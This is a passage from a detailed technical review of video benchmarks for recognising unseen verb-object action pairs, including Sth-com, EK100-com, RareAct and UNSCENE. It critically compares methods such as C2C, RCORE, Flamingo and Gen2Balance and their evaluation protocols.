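C2C built the Sth-com dataset from the Something-Else split. It kept only verb-object pairs with more than five clips and ensured that every verb and object in the test set also occurs in training. It then swapped some clips between the training and test sets so that the test set includes both seen and unseen pairs. Ahn and colleagues built EK100-com from EPIC-Kitchens in much the same way.

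| | Sth-com | EK100-com |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 79,465 | 71,238 |
| Verbs | 161 | 81 |
| Objects | 248 | 216 |
| Possible pairs | 39,928 | 17,496 |
| Pairs with clips | 5,124 (12.8%) | 1,320 (7.5%) |
| Pairs in the training clips | 3,451 | 1,133 |
| Unseen pairs in the test | 956 | 187 |

The unseen pairs in the EK100-com test include actions as common as putting down a knife and taking a plate. EPIC-Kitchens already had separate training and validation clips, but once Ahn and colleagues had dropped the rare pairs, only 3 of the 836 validation pairs were missing from training. They therefore had to create unseen pairs by moving whole pairs from one set to the other.

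The counts for EK100-com also imply that its validation and test clips share the same 187 unseen pairs. Ahn and colleagues use the validation clips to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so they select the model partly for its accuracy on the same pairs it is tested on, though in different clips. In Sth-com, the validation and test sets have no unseen pairs in common.

Sth-com's labels can be incomplete, because a Something-Something clip can involve two objects and the label keeps only one. Many test clips have the label "covering something with something" and the object "paper". In 66% of its errors on these clips, C2C answered "pencil", and nearly all of those clips do show someone covering a pencil with paper. EPIC-Kitchens labels avoid this problem because they have one verb and one object. Jiang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Image Classification*, introduced a third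 video benchmark for unseen pairs, C-EgoExo.

### Two protocols for scoring the same model

The networks train only on seen pairs, so they tend to score unseen pairs lower. The older "closed" protocol compensates for this in two ways.

First, it allows only answers that occur somewhere in the dataset. In Sth-com, 36,477 of the possible pairs are missing from training, and the protocol allows at most 1,673 of them as answers. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a model whose first choice is "close window". That pair is not in the dataset, so the protocol skips it and the model gets credit for its second choice, "open drawer".

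Second, the protocol adds a constant to the scores of all seen pairs and tries every value from very low to very high. The published accuracy on unseen pairs is the highest over all constants, which occurs when the constant is so low that the model can only predict unseen pairs. This amounts to telling the model that the answer is an unseen pair. The published harmonic mean of seen accuracy S and unseen accuracy U, 2SU / (S + U), is also the highest over all constants, and finding the best constant requires the test labels.

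*C2C* reports both kinds of score for one small network. On unseen pairs, the network's accuracy was 41.0% under the closed protocol and 18.7% without the constant. On seen pairs, it hardly differed, at 39.4% and 37.5%.

The "open" protocol comes from image recognition. *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2021) argues that it is unrealistic to assume that only the pairs in the test set are valid. Ahn and colleagues score all 39,928 pairs in Sth-com and add no constant to the scores. These pairs include nonsense such as tearing a remote control into two pieces, which a good recogniser should be able to reject by itself.

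Models that score almost the same under the closed protocol can differ much more under the open one. *Zero-Shot Compositional Video Learning with Coding Rate Reduction*, a 2025 paper, introduces a method that keeps verb and object features separate. When Ahn and colleagues reimplemented it, its closed harmonic mean was 42.6%, compared with 42.8% for C2C. Under the open protocol, it scored 25.3% on unseen pairs, compared with 30.1% for C2C.

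Some methods have scores only under the closed protocol. *Zero-shot Compositional Action Recognition with Neural Logic Constraints* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) added logical rules to the training. One rule is that a clip with a high score for "napkin falls like a feather" must also score highly for the verb "falls like a feather" and the object "napkin". The rules raised closed accuracy on unseen pairs from 55.1% for C2C to 57.9%. Ahn and colleagues could not test the method under the open protocol because its code was not public.

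These comparisons also leave out video language models. *Zero-Shot Compositional Video Learning with Coding Rate Reduction* (2025) reports that the lists of 161 verbs and 248 objects were too long for the two models tested. Ahn and colleagues left out video language models because these models answer in words and often don't provide a score for every pair.

### How C2C combines a verb and an object

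The simplest approach is to score verbs and objects separately and combine the two scores. C2C also estimates how well each verb and object go together in the clip:

1. A pretrained network turns the frames into features. One small module averages them over time to describe the object, and another compares neighbouring frames to describe the movement.
2. C2C gives every verb and every object a score, according to how closely these features match a learned description of it.
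3. For each verb, it scores how well every object fits the clip if that verb is right. It does the same for each object and every verb.
4. The score for "closing drawer" is the average of two products. One is the score for closing times the score for a drawer given closing, and the other is the score for a drawer times the score for closing given a drawer.

The third step makes sense because an action can change how an object looks. A book being bent looks different from one being closed. C2C also tests a penalty for overlap between the verb features and the object features. On verbs that deform objects, such as squeezing and twisting, the penalty raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 27.5% to 36.7%.

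In tests by Ahn and colleagues, a CLIP model that scored verbs and objects separately got 18.5% on the unseen pairs of Sth-com, while C2C with the same CLIP got 30.1%. But the third step learns only from seen pairs, so the network may learn that a drawer makes opening likely, whatever the hand is doing.

### When the object decides the verb

In an experiment with ten verbs and ten objects, Ahn and colleagues found that a network learned objects faster than verbs. All ten verbs were kinds of moving and pushing, such as "moving something up", and many differed only in direction or distance. The objects included a ball, a book and a knife, which are easy to tell apart. So the experiment shows that objects are easier to learn than this kind of verb, and the difference may be smaller for verbs such as tearing.

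In a second experiment, they tied each of four verbs to a single object, so that one movement always came with a book, for example, and another with a bottle. Each of the four pairs had 40 training clips. CLIP then recognised the objects well in the other twelve pairs, but its verb accuracy was below the 25% expected from random guessing, which means that the object was leading it to the wrong verb. A network that started from random weights did the same, so CLIP's earlier training was not the cause.

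In this training set, the object predicts the verb label as well as the movement does, much like position and shape in the star and moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. Real training data ties verbs to objects less tightly, so Ahn and colleagues defined two measures for ordinary models. Both use only the clips of unseen pairs that the model got wrong:

False Seen Prediction = share of these errors in which the model answered with a seen pair

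False Co-occurrence Prediction = share of these errors in which it answered with a frequent seen pair

A pair is frequent if its training clip count is more than one standard deviation above the average for seen pairs. For C2C with CLIP on Sth-com, False Seen Prediction rose from 53% to 63% during training, and False Co-occurrence Prediction rose from 26% to 29%. Seen pairs are less than 9% of all possible pairs, so random errors would rarely be seen pairs. Most often, the model got the object right and the verb wrong.

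Some of these errors don't come from relying on the object. C2C often labelled "squeezing plastic bag" as "squeezing bag", a seen pair. This counts towards False Seen Prediction, although the verb is right and the two objects are hard to tell apart. Both measures are also shares of the errors, so they don't show how many errors there are.

Individual errors are more convincing. On Sth-com, C2C misclassified 60 clips of someone closing a drawer, and labelled 31 of them "opening drawer". Opening is the most common verb in the training clips with drawers, at 37%. On EK100-com, C2C misclassified 340 clips of someone putting down a knife, most often as "take knife".

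### RCORE: training on made-up pairs and reversed frames

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, RCORE, adds two things to C2C. The first gives the network practice with pairs that have no training clips:

1. Take a training clip, such as someone opening a box, and find the region that moves.
2. Blend a still frame from a clip with another object, such as a book, into that region at up to half strength. The clip then counts partly as "opening box" and partly as "opening book", in proportion to the blend.
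3. Add "opening book" to the possible answers for that training step. Listing all pairs from the start makes accuracy on unseen pairs worse, because most of them would only ever be wrong answers.
4. Penalise the network unless "opening book" outscores, by a set margin, the frequent training pairs that share its verb or its object.

StillMix also blends still frames into clips, but it keeps the clip's label to train the recogniser to ignore the still frame. RCORE changes the object in the label and keeps the verb.

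RCORE's second addition penalises the network if its verb features for a clip resemble those for the same clip in reverse, or if it is confident about the verb after the frames have been shuffled. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between forward and reversed verb features was 0.92 with C2C and −0.79 with RCORE.

The penalty treats every verb as if its direction mattered. This could discard useful evidence, because some actions look much the same backwards and people can identify many Something-Something actions from shuffled frames. Verb accuracy with CLIP on the seen pairs of Sth-com still rose from 63.6% to 65.7%, so any such loss was smaller than the gain.

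### What a video-trained network changes

Ahn and colleagues tested both methods on CLIP, which learned from still images, and on InternVideo2, which also learned from video. All scores below are for the open protocol without a constant.

| Collection and starting network | Method | Verb, unseen pairs | Object, unseen pairs | Both right, seen pairs | Both right, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
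| Sth-com, CLIP | C2C | 54.36% | 56.10% | 46.31% | 30.08% |
| Sth-com, CLIP | RCORE | 59.00% | 56.34% | 44.99% | 33.90% |
| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | C2C | 63.29% | 63.44% | 51.50% | 39.53% |
| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | RCORE | 66.65% | 64.56% | 50.20% | 43.98% |
| EK100-com, CLIP | C2C | 49.57% | 46.99% | 42.70% | 21.56% |
| EK100-com, CLIP | RCORE | 54.31% | 49.88% | 39.70% | 28.41% |
| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | C2C | 57.01% | 52.31% | 47.30% | 30.33% |
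| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | RCORE | 59.78% | 56.00% | 41.03% | 37.31% |

Changing the pretrained network helped more than changing the method. On the unseen pairs of Sth-com, C2C gained 9.5 points from switching from CLIP to InternVideo2, and 3.8 points from adding RCORE while keeping CLIP. Part of the larger gain may come from InternVideo2's training videos, which presumably include many of the "unseen" actions, such as closing a drawer.

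With InternVideo2, C2C's gap between seen and unseen pairs narrowed but did not close, falling from 16 points to 12 on Sth-com and from 21 to 17 on EK100-com. C2C did worse with a version of InternVideo2 whose vision network is about 11 times larger, scoring 35.0% on the unseen pairs of Sth-com.

In the same table, C2C's object accuracy on Sth-com with CLIP was 12 points lower on unseen pairs than on seen ones, a larger drop than the 9 points for verbs. Objects therefore seem harder to recognise when paired with an unfamiliar verb, perhaps because people hold them differently or change their shape.

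### The compositional gap

If a model's errors on verbs had nothing to do with its errors on objects, its accuracy on pairs would be the product of the two accuracies. Ahn and colleagues define the compositional gap as the difference between the measured accuracy and this product:

gap = pair accuracy − (verb accuracy × object accuracy)

On the unseen pairs of Sth-com, RCORE with CLIP has accuracies of 59.00% and 56.34% on the two parts of the label, which multiply to 33.24%. Its measured accuracy on the whole pair is 33.90%, a gap of +0.66 points. For C2C, the product is 30.50% and the measured accuracy is 30.08%, a gap of −0.42 points. A negative gap means that the model gets only the verb or only the object right more often than it would if the two were independent, as when it answers "opening drawer" for a closing drawer.

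These differences are small and depend on how the gap is calculated. When Ahn and colleagues calculated it for each pair and then averaged, C2C's gap on unseen pairs became positive (+0.16, against +0.64 for RCORE). Adding a constant to the scores of unseen pairs also raised C2C's gap to +1.72, well above RCORE's, without changing how it recognised verbs or objects. Ahn and colleagues use the gap only as a diagnostic, and accuracy on unseen pairs is a better basis for choosing between the models.

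### What RCORE gives up

RCORE did worse than C2C on seen pairs in every row of the table. The loss on those pairs was about 1.3 points on Sth-com. On EK100-com with InternVideo2, RCORE lost 6.3 points on seen pairs and gained 7.0 on unseen ones. At those rates, it gets more clips right than C2C only if at least 47% of them show unseen pairs. The researchers built the EK100-com test so that 56% do. C2C would probably do better on the original EPIC-Kitchens clips, where almost every pair was seen in training. For Sth-com with InternVideo2, the same threshold is 23%.

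A constant correction can also give C2C some of RCORE's gain. Ahn and colleagues chose the constant using the validation clips, which is fair because it doesn't use the test labels. With CLIP on Sth-com, the correction raised C2C's accuracy on unseen pairs from 30.1% to 34.0%, the same as RCORE's, but lowered its accuracy on seen pairs to 42.1%, against 45.0% for RCORE. With InternVideo2, the corrected C2C was 1.8 points behind RCORE on seen pairs and 1.3 behind on unseen pairs. RCORE is still better, but by less than in the table. The best constant for RCORE was zero, so it needed no correction.

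### Separate networks for verbs and objects

*Reachability Is Not Generalization* tests a simpler remedy on three assembly video datasets. It compares a single network for both verbs and objects with two separately trained networks, one for each, whose scores are combined.

| Collection | One network: seen, unseen | One network with C2C | Two networks | Two networks with C2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
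| MECCANO | 48.4%, 1.7% | 27.9%, 13.2% | 44.3%, 12.8% | 46.6%, 16.5% |
| HAViD | 51.1%, 7.9% | 52.7%, 19.9% | 52.8%, 21.1% | 52.0%, 21.9% |
| IMPACT | 51.0%, 6.1% | 47.9%, 14.7% | 49.0%, 23.3% | 49.5%, 22.9% |

Two networks did far better than one on unseen pairs, and little worse on seen pairs except on MECCANO. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers froze half of each network, so having more weights to train doesn't fully explain it. C2C helped the single network a lot but added little to two networks on HAViD and IMPACT. This suggests that a shared network mixes up verbs and objects in its features, and that C2C partly corrects this. The tests are small, with only 6 unseen pairs on MECCANO and 13 on HAViD.

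Objects were sometimes harder to recognise than verbs. On HAViD, which has 29 objects and 11 verbs, the two networks got only the object wrong in 39.6% of the unseen clips and only the verb wrong in 12.9%. On IMPACT, which has 18 objects and 22 verbs, the figures were 15.1% and 32.6%. In all three collections, the networks made more errors on whichever had more labels, objects or verbs. With only three collections, other differences between them could explain this pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that objects are always easier.

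Accuracy on an unseen pair also rose with the amount of training data for its verb and object in other pairs, with rank correlations of 0.49 on MECCANO, 0.56 on IMPACT and 0.69 on HAViD. Pairs whose verb and object were common in training did best, and those with rare ones scored close to zero.

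## RareAct: unusual actions found on the web

Many of the unseen pairs in Sth-com and EK100-com are ordinary actions. *RareAct* (Miech, Alayrac and colleagues, 2020) instead collects real videos of rare actions, such as hammering a phone, cutting a keyboard or microwaving shoes. It is only a test set, intended mainly for models trained on HowTo100M, a collection of narrated instruction videos.

### Choosing the pairs and sorting the clips

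Miech and colleagues used the transcribed speech in HowTo100M to find verbs and nouns that each occurred often but rarely or never occurred together. A model trained on HowTo100M should therefore know both words in a pair, so if it fails, the combination is the likely reason. This method gave 122 pairs made from 19 verbs and 38 nouns, about a sixth of the possible combinations. Ten of the verbs are paired with "phone", including "fry", "drill" and "weigh".

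The researchers typed each pair into the search box of a video site, took the top results that were not in HowTo100M, and cut every video into consecutive 10-second clips. Annotators watched each clip on a loop and chose one of seven options. These are the options for a video found by searching for "hammer phone":

| What the annotator sees | How the test uses the clip |
|---|---|
| Somebody hammers a phone | Positive |
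| Somebody hammers a nail, and there is no phone | Hard negative |
| A phone, but no hammering | Hard negative |
| Somebody hammers a nail, and a phone is also visible | Hard negative |
| Neither hammering nor a phone | Negative |
| Something too unclear to judge | Dropped |
| A video that is unsuitable as a whole | All its clips dropped |

The result was 7,607 clips from 905 videos, of which 1,765 (23%) are positives. The others are useful too, because someone who plans to hammer a phone on camera will usually show it and talk about it first. Those clips have the same person, phone and workbench as the positives, so a recogniser can't separate them by the setting.

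The fourth option is the most difficult kind of hard negative because the clip contains everything the text mentions, so the model has to detect that the hammer is hitting something else.

Miech and colleagues also used the positive clips for each pair as negatives when testing the other pairs. A clip of someone drilling a phone is a hard negative for "hammer phone", while a clip of someone weighing a banana is an ordinary negative.

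### Why clips from one video must not count separately

For each pair, the model scores how well every clip matches the text, and the clips are ranked by score. For each positive clip, one calculates the share of clips ranked at or above it that are positive. The average of these shares is the average precision for that pair, and the mean over all 122 pairs is the mean average precision.

Some videos contain many positive clips and others only one. Clips from the same video look alike, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest, and without weighting, a video with many clips would count many times. Miech and colleagues therefore weight each clip by 1 divided by the number of annotated clips from its video.

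In this invented example, video A has four clips of a phone being hammered and video B has one. Two other videos each have one clip without hammering, marked N. Two models rank the seven clips as follows, from best match to worst.

| Ranking | Plain average precision | Weighted average precision |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, N, N, B | 94% | 75% |
| B, N, N, A, A, A, A | 70% | 72% |

Each model finds one of the two videos and ranks both wrong clips above the other video, so the models should score about the same. Plain average precision puts the first model 24 points ahead only because video A is longer. With weights, the four clips from A count a quarter each. The first model ranks them above both wrong clips, so their precision is 1. When B appears, the positives weigh 2 out of a total of 4, so the precision is 0.5. The two videos count equally, so the first model's weighted average precision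 is 75%.

RareAct's main measure is the mean of this weighted version over all pairs. As an alternative, Miech and colleagues calculate the ordinary score on one randomly chosen clip from each video and average over 100 such draws. This average was 3 to 4 points higher for every method they tested.

### What the first baselines show

The baseline was S3D, a video network trained on HowTo100M to match clips with speech. The researchers queried it either with the whole verb-noun pair as one text, or with the verb and the noun separately, and then added or multiplied the two scores.

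| Query | Without hard negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Verb score × noun score | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Verb score + noun score | 35.4 | 27.0 |
| Verb and noun as one text | 40.7 | 30.5 |

A random ranking would score around 1, so S3D had learned a lot that carries over to these pairs. Adding the hard negatives makes the average ranking only about 15% longer but lowers the best score by a quarter.

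Miech and colleagues conclude that detecting the verb and the noun separately is not enough, because the joint query scored highest. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Adding the separate verb and noun scores achieves most of the joint query's score, and the joint query's lead shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.5 when the hard negatives are added. A model that recognised the combination should gain an advantage on clips that show only the verb or only the noun, but the joint query lost 25% of its score and the sum lost 24%. The paper gives no scores for the verb alone or the noun alone, which would have shown how well a single word performs.

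The researchers were also surprised that adding the scores worked better than multiplying them, since multiplying is closer to requiring both words to match. One possible reason is that similarity scores of this kind can be negative. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a clip that matches neither word could rank near the top.

The published counts suggest that the test "without hard negatives" may still have contained some. The paper lists 33 positives, 395 hard negatives and 1,735 ordinary negatives for "hammer phone". All the other pairs together have 1,732 positives, so the ordinary negatives seem to include every one of them. But 348 of those clips show either hammering or a phone, which makes them hard negatives by the paper's own definition. The counts for the other 121 pairs follow the same pattern. This may be only a flaw in the tables, but if the evaluation used the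 same lists, hard negatives lower the model's score by more than the ten points reported.

### Rare in speech is not the same as rare in life

RareAct's pairs are rarely mentioned in instructional videos, but several are common actions, such as "wash window", "wash potato", "open microwave" and "peel corn". People who heat food on camera open the microwave without saying so, and someone washing a window may talk about cleaning it instead. HowTo100M could therefore show an action many times even though its name hardly occurs in the text. "Wash" is the most common verb in RareAct, with 18 of the 122 pairs and 17% of the positive clips.

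The ordinary pairs are still useful, because a model has to connect a verb and a noun that rarely appeared together in the text. But a score on "wash window" is weak evidence of how well a recogniser handles a strange event, and the average combines both kinds of pair.

The average also depends heavily on a few clips. Seven pairs, including "unplug phone" and "spray banana", have one positive clip each, and 25 have fewer than five. Every pair has equal weight in the mean, so "unplug phone" with its single clip counts as much as "peel coconut" with 72. A pair with one positive clip scores roughly 100% if the model ranks that clip first and 50% if it ranks it second. That difference changes the mean by about 0.4 points, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

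The abstract describes RareAct as a test of zero-shot and few-shot recognition and calls both unsolved, but every result in the paper is zero-shot. The small number of clips may also explain why there are no few-shot results. Because 31 of the pairs have five or fewer positive clips, an evaluation with five training examples per action would leave no positive clips to test on for those pairs.

RareAct's clips are real, but they don't necessarily require a recogniser to follow movement. "Drill", "hammer" and "microwave" are names of tools as well as verbs, and they account for 30 of the pairs. A single frame of a drill bit in a phone is enough to name the action. RareAct removes the usual link between object and verb, so that a keyboard no longer suggests typing, but the tool is often still visible.

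### CLIP, Flamingo and two scores of 40.7

CLIP, a contrastive image-text model, was the next to raise the score. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model beat S3D on RareAct by 10 points. The paper lists S3D at 30.5, the score with hard negatives.

Flamingo is a video language model from DeepMind that combines a frozen language model with a frozen image network. *Flamingo* (2022) reports a RareAct score of 60.8 and gives 40.7 as the previous best. S3D also scored 40.7 on the easier version of the test, without hard negatives, but the match looks like a coincidence, and the comparison very probably didn't mix the two versions. *Flamingo* takes the 40.7 from the CLIP paper, and 30.5 plus CLIP's gain of about 10 gives the same figure.

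| Model | What it learned from | Without hard negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | Narrated instruction videos | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| CLIP | Images and text from the web | | 40.7 |
| Flamingo, 3 billion parameters | Web pages, images and short videos with text | | 58.4 |
| Flamingo, 9 billion parameters | The same | | 57.9 |
| Flamingo, 80 billion parameters | The same | | 60.8 |

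The Flamingo rows assume that its test included the hard negatives, as the comparison with CLIP implies.

The researchers turned each pair into a caption such as "a person hammers a phone" and measured the probability Flamingo gave that caption for each clip, so the model didn't have to produce the name of the action. They didn't change the wording after seeing the results, because they used RareAct only for the final evaluation.

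The size of Flamingo's language model made little difference to its score. The largest Flamingo has about 25 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored 2.4 points higher, and the middle one scored slightly lower than the smallest. All three use the same image network, so most of the ability RareAct tests probably comes from that network, or from how training connected images with text.

It is less clear why Flamingo beat CLIP by 20 points on RareAct. On Kinetics-700, where a model chooses among 700 ordinary actions, CLIP scored 69.6% with no examples, while Flamingo's best score was 64.2%, even with examples in the prompt. One explanation is that Flamingo's language model processes the caption word by word while attending to the video, whereas CLIP reduces the picture and the text to one vector each and compares them. Word-by-word processing would help with unusual combinations in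 particular. But the tests also differ in format, since RareAct compares many clips against one caption and Kinetics compares many captions against one clip. A language model assigns some captions a higher probability than others whatever the video shows, which hurts it only when it has to choose between captions, as on Kinetics.

The clips may also have differed slightly, because *Flamingo* used only the YouTube videos that were still public in April 2022. If RareAct loses videos at the same rate as Kinetics, about 3% a year, about 50 of the 905 would have been gone by then. A pair with only one positive clip can't be scored if that clip is missing.

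### Whether the models had seen such videos before

Miech and colleagues kept RareAct's videos separate from HowTo100M and chose the pairs by their frequency in HowTo100M. These precautions protect the test for S3D, but they don't ensure that the actions are new to models trained on other parts of the web, where people have posted videos of themselves drilling and microwaving phones for years. RareAct draws on top-ranked search results, so its videos may be among the most widely shared of their kind.

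Flamingo is less likely to have trained on exact copies of RareAct's videos, because its 27 million training videos came from fewer than ten websites, none of them YouTube. But it also learned from 43 million web pages with pictures and more than two billion captioned images, and a news story about a microwaved phone would teach it that verb-object pair as well as a video would. Nobody has published counts of RareAct's pairs in the training data of CLIP or Flamingo, so the models' scores show that they recognise these actions, but not whether they had to combine a known verb with a known object to do it.

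### Two captions to choose from

*ViLMA* (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2023) uses RareAct to test whether a model scores a true caption for a clip above a false one. Guessing gets 50%. The researchers wrote a true caption for each clip, such as "cutting a keyboard", and had language models make false ones by replacing either the verb or the object with something more usual, such as "typing on a keyboard" or "cutting bread". Three people judged each example, and the researchers kept the 1,443 for which at least two found the true caption right and the false one wrong.

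| Model | Input | Picks the true caption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text only | 25.9% |
| OPT | Text only | 23.9% |
| ClipBERT | Video and text | 40.7% |
| BLIP-2 | Image and text | 74.5% |
| VindLU | Video and text | 93.1% |
| CLIP | Image and text | 93.9% |
| CLIP4Clip | Video and text | 94.1% |

The text-only models did much worse than guessing because they choose the more likely sentence, which in RareAct is always meant to be the false one. This is a strength of RareAct's clips. In two of Kesen and colleagues' other tests, a language model scored well above chance without any video because the false captions sounded odd.

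CLIP scored about 94% here and 40.7 on RareAct, but the two tests differ in what CLIP has to distinguish. The false caption usually names an object or activity missing from the picture, such as bread or typing for a clip of an angle grinder cutting a keyboard. On RareAct, CLIP has to rank the positives above all the hard negatives, which include clips that contain the right object and the right tool.

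CLIP's result also supports the suspicion that single frames are enough to recognise many of these actions. It learned from still images and has no component for movement, but it did as well as the best of the twelve video models.

### Gen2Balance: training on generated videos of rare actions

*Gen2Balance* (Gatti, Jenni and colleagues, 2026) used RareAct for the few-shot test that the original paper had left out. It addresses long-tailed training data, in which a few actions have hundreds of clips and many have a handful. It generates artificial videos until every action has as many clips as the most common one.

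The main difficulty is getting a video generator to show the right thing. Asked for "robot dancing", which in Kinetics means a person who dances like a robot, the generator produced dancing machines. The procedure therefore has several steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that takes video as well as text, looks at five real training clips of the action and writes a profile of it. The profile defines the action, lists what a video must show and names mistakes to avoid. For "cut keyboard" it asks for a cutting tool and flying debris, and rules out typing.
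2. From the profile alone, Gemini writes hundreds of different descriptions that vary the place, the people, the camera and the lighting. Leaving out the five clips at this stage keeps the descriptions from all resembling them.
3. WAN 2.1, an openly available video generator, turns each description into a four-second clip.
4. A recogniser trains on the real and generated clips together, and then for a shorter time on the real clips only, to correct for the artificial look of the others.

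Both training stages also use a loss that helps the rare actions. For a clip of class c, it is

L = −log( N_c e^(η_c) / Σ_j N_j e^(η_j) )

where η_j is the network's score for class j and N_j is the number of real clips of that class. This amounts to adding the logarithm of N_j to each score during training. A class with 990 clips gets a bonus of 6.9 and a class with 5 clips gets 1.6, so the rare class must learn to score 5.3 higher to win. In testing there is no bonus, and the rare class keeps its lead.

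Gatti and colleagues reduced 100 Kinetics classes to between 5 and 990 training clips each. Their method averaged 72.6% accuracy on ordinary test clips, compared with 65.6% for the best existing methods and 80.4% for training on the full set of real clips. The training procedure mattered as much as the generated clips. Adding generated clips to the training set with an ordinary loss lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 50.8%.

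In a comparison relevant to static cues, the researchers replaced the generated videos with still images generated from the same descriptions. On the classes with the fewest real clips, the stills gave 53.2% and the videos 62.1%. The gap may not come from movement alone, since the images and videos came from different generators, but the researchers had deliberately picked many Kinetics classes that depend on movement.

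### Gains of 31.9 and 48.0 points

For the RareAct experiment, Gatti and colleagues selected 22 actions with at least 50 usable clips each. They trained on five clips per action and tested on 45, and no video supplied clips to both sides. They added these actions to the 100 Kinetics classes, so the recogniser had to choose among 122 labels. (That this equals the number of pairs in RareAct is an accident.)

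| Training method | 22 RareAct actions | 30 Kinetics classes with few clips | 11 largest Kinetics classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3% | 22.9% | 94.7% |
| Loss above, real clips only | 23.2% | 47.3% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary, then scores adjusted for class size | 27.8% | 53.1% | 74.1% |
| Gen2Balance | 59.7% | 59.3% | 86.4% |

The paper reports gains of 31.9% and 48.0% on the RareAct actions, both in percentage points. The first is over the best existing method (59.7 minus 27.8), and the second is over ordinary training. The table gives the second gain as 48.4, so the 48.0 is slightly off or comes from a slightly different run.

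The gain is much larger than on the Kinetics classes with few clips, where Gen2Balance led the best existing method by 6.2 points. This is mostly because the other methods did badly on RareAct. The network had been pretrained on unlabelled Kinetics clips, which helped it on the Kinetics classes. The RareAct actions are also easy to confuse. Four of the 22 involve a pumpkin, which people cut, measure, spray or weigh, and five involve washing something. With five clips of each action, a network has little chance to learn whether the pumpkin or the knife matters.

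Gatti and colleagues conclude from this result that their method works for actions that are rare in the real world as well as in the data. But at least half a dozen of the 22 actions are not rare in the real world, including washing windows, washing potatoes and peeling corn. The generator was also presumably trained on a great deal of web video, so it may have had many examples of an action that is scarce in the recogniser's training set. The researchers checked for copying on the Kinetics classes and found that the generated clips resembled the test clips less than the real training clips did (0.68 against 0.76 on a similarity scale). This is evidence that the generator did not copy test videos, but it doesn't show whether the generator can produce an action it has never seen.

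The 59.7% is also not comparable with Flamingo's 60.8. The first is the share of clips that a model labelled correctly after training on the actions, while Flamingo's score is a weighted precision without any training on them. Gatti and colleagues count every clip equally, so if many of the 45 test clips for an action come from one long video, their score has the problem that Miech and colleagues' weights were meant to solve.

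### Whether RareAct is full of wrong labels

Gatti and colleagues selected their own clips because they found "substantial annotation noise" in RareAct, and reported that "most clips were unrelated to their assigned class". If this meant that most of RareAct's positives were wrong, every score so far would be nearly meaningless.

More likely, they were counting the intended negatives. RareAct assigns each clip to the pair whose search found it, and 77% of the clips don't show that action. The annotators recorded this on purpose, and it makes the hard-negative test possible. If the assigned pair is read as a label, most clips will seem mislabelled even if the annotators made no mistakes.

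The clip counts support the same conclusion. In the 2020 tables, only "peel coconut" and "wash chair" have 50 or more positives, and only "wash chair" is among the 22. If Gatti and colleagues had only removed bad clips from the positives, they could have kept just that one action. But they also kept "weigh pumpkin" and "peel corn", which had six positives each. So they must have used clips that the original annotators had not marked as positive, or added clips from somewhere else. Cutting the positives into shorter pieces would not be enough, since each of the six 10-second clips would have to yield more than eight pieces. One of their actions, "hammer rock", is not among RareAct's 122 pairs.

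Some of the original labels may also be wrong. If the six positives of "weigh pumpkin" really became 50 with no new videos, the original annotators missed most of the clips that show the action, and the benchmark would have penalised a model for correctly ranking those clips highly. Miech and colleagues publish no figures on how often two annotators agreed, so the error rate is unknown. Gatti and colleagues have released their selection of clips, and comparing it with the original annotations would show how many of the clips they kept were labelled negative in 2020.

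## Video language models: unusual scenes, misleading objects and questions that need motion

On RareAct, Flamingo only had to score each clip against a fixed caption. Most newer tests ask a video language model a question about the clip, which it answers by picking from a few options, saying yes or no, or writing a description. The format changes what a score means, because random guessing gets 0.25% on the 400 Kinetics labels, 25% with four choices and 50% on a yes/no question. A score of 40% is therefore far above chance on Kinetics but below chance on yes/no questions.

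The language model also adds a source of error that an ordinary recogniser lacks. It has learned from text which actions usually happen where, so it can give a likely answer without using the video. Researchers call this expectation a language prior, and its effect can look just like background reliance. If a model answers "skiing" for an empty snowy mountain, the video encoder, which turns the frames into numbers for the language model, may have linked snow to skiing. Or the encoder may have represented the snow correctly, and the language model inferred skiing from it.

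Many models also tend to answer yes to whatever a question suggests, and a model that always answers yes gets half of a set of balanced yes/no questions right. Test designers therefore often ask two questions with opposite answers and give credit only if both are answered correctly. Always answering yes then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%.

### UNSCENE: boxing in a library

In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this rule for UNSCENE, a test of 1,320 YouTube videos that they collected and labelled by hand. In 719 of the videos, people do something unusual for the place, such as boxing in a library or kicking a ball on a basketball court. The other 601 show places with nobody in them, such as a snowy mountain.

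GPT-4 Turbo generated the wrong answers from the labels, without the videos, so they are a fair sample of language priors. For a basketball court, it generated dunking, throwing a ball, a lay-up and crossover dribbling, and for kicking a ball, several kinds of soccer field. The researchers picked one wrong answer at random and paired a question about it with a question about the true label. Some wrong answers could be true by accident, since a person who kicks a ball on a court may also throw it. Each unusual video has one pair of questions about the action and another about the scene, while each empty video has one pair about the action, for 4,078 questions in total.

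| Model | Action, empty scene | Action, unusual setting | Scene, unusual setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Chat-UniVi | 6.7% | 22.5% | 23.4% | 17.5% |
| VideoChat | 33.6% | 22.1% | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| ST-LLM | 24.8% | 44.4% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| VideoChat2 | 30.8% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 41.3% |
| MASH-VLM | 54.9% | 38.4% | 80.3% | 57.9% |

Video-ChatGPT's 9% is far below the 25% for guessing, probably because it often gave the same answer to both questions in a pair.

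MASH-VLM, the researchers' own model, has the highest average score by more than 16 points. But it did worse than ST-LLM and VideoChat2 on the score closest to action recognition, which covers what people are doing in an unusual place. Its lead comes from naming the place and from recognising that no action is happening in empty scenes. GPT-3.5 also graded each model's free descriptions of the videos from 0 to 5. For actions in unusual settings, MASH-VLM and ST-LLM both got 2.8 and VideoChat2 got 2.7.

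### What separating space from time gained

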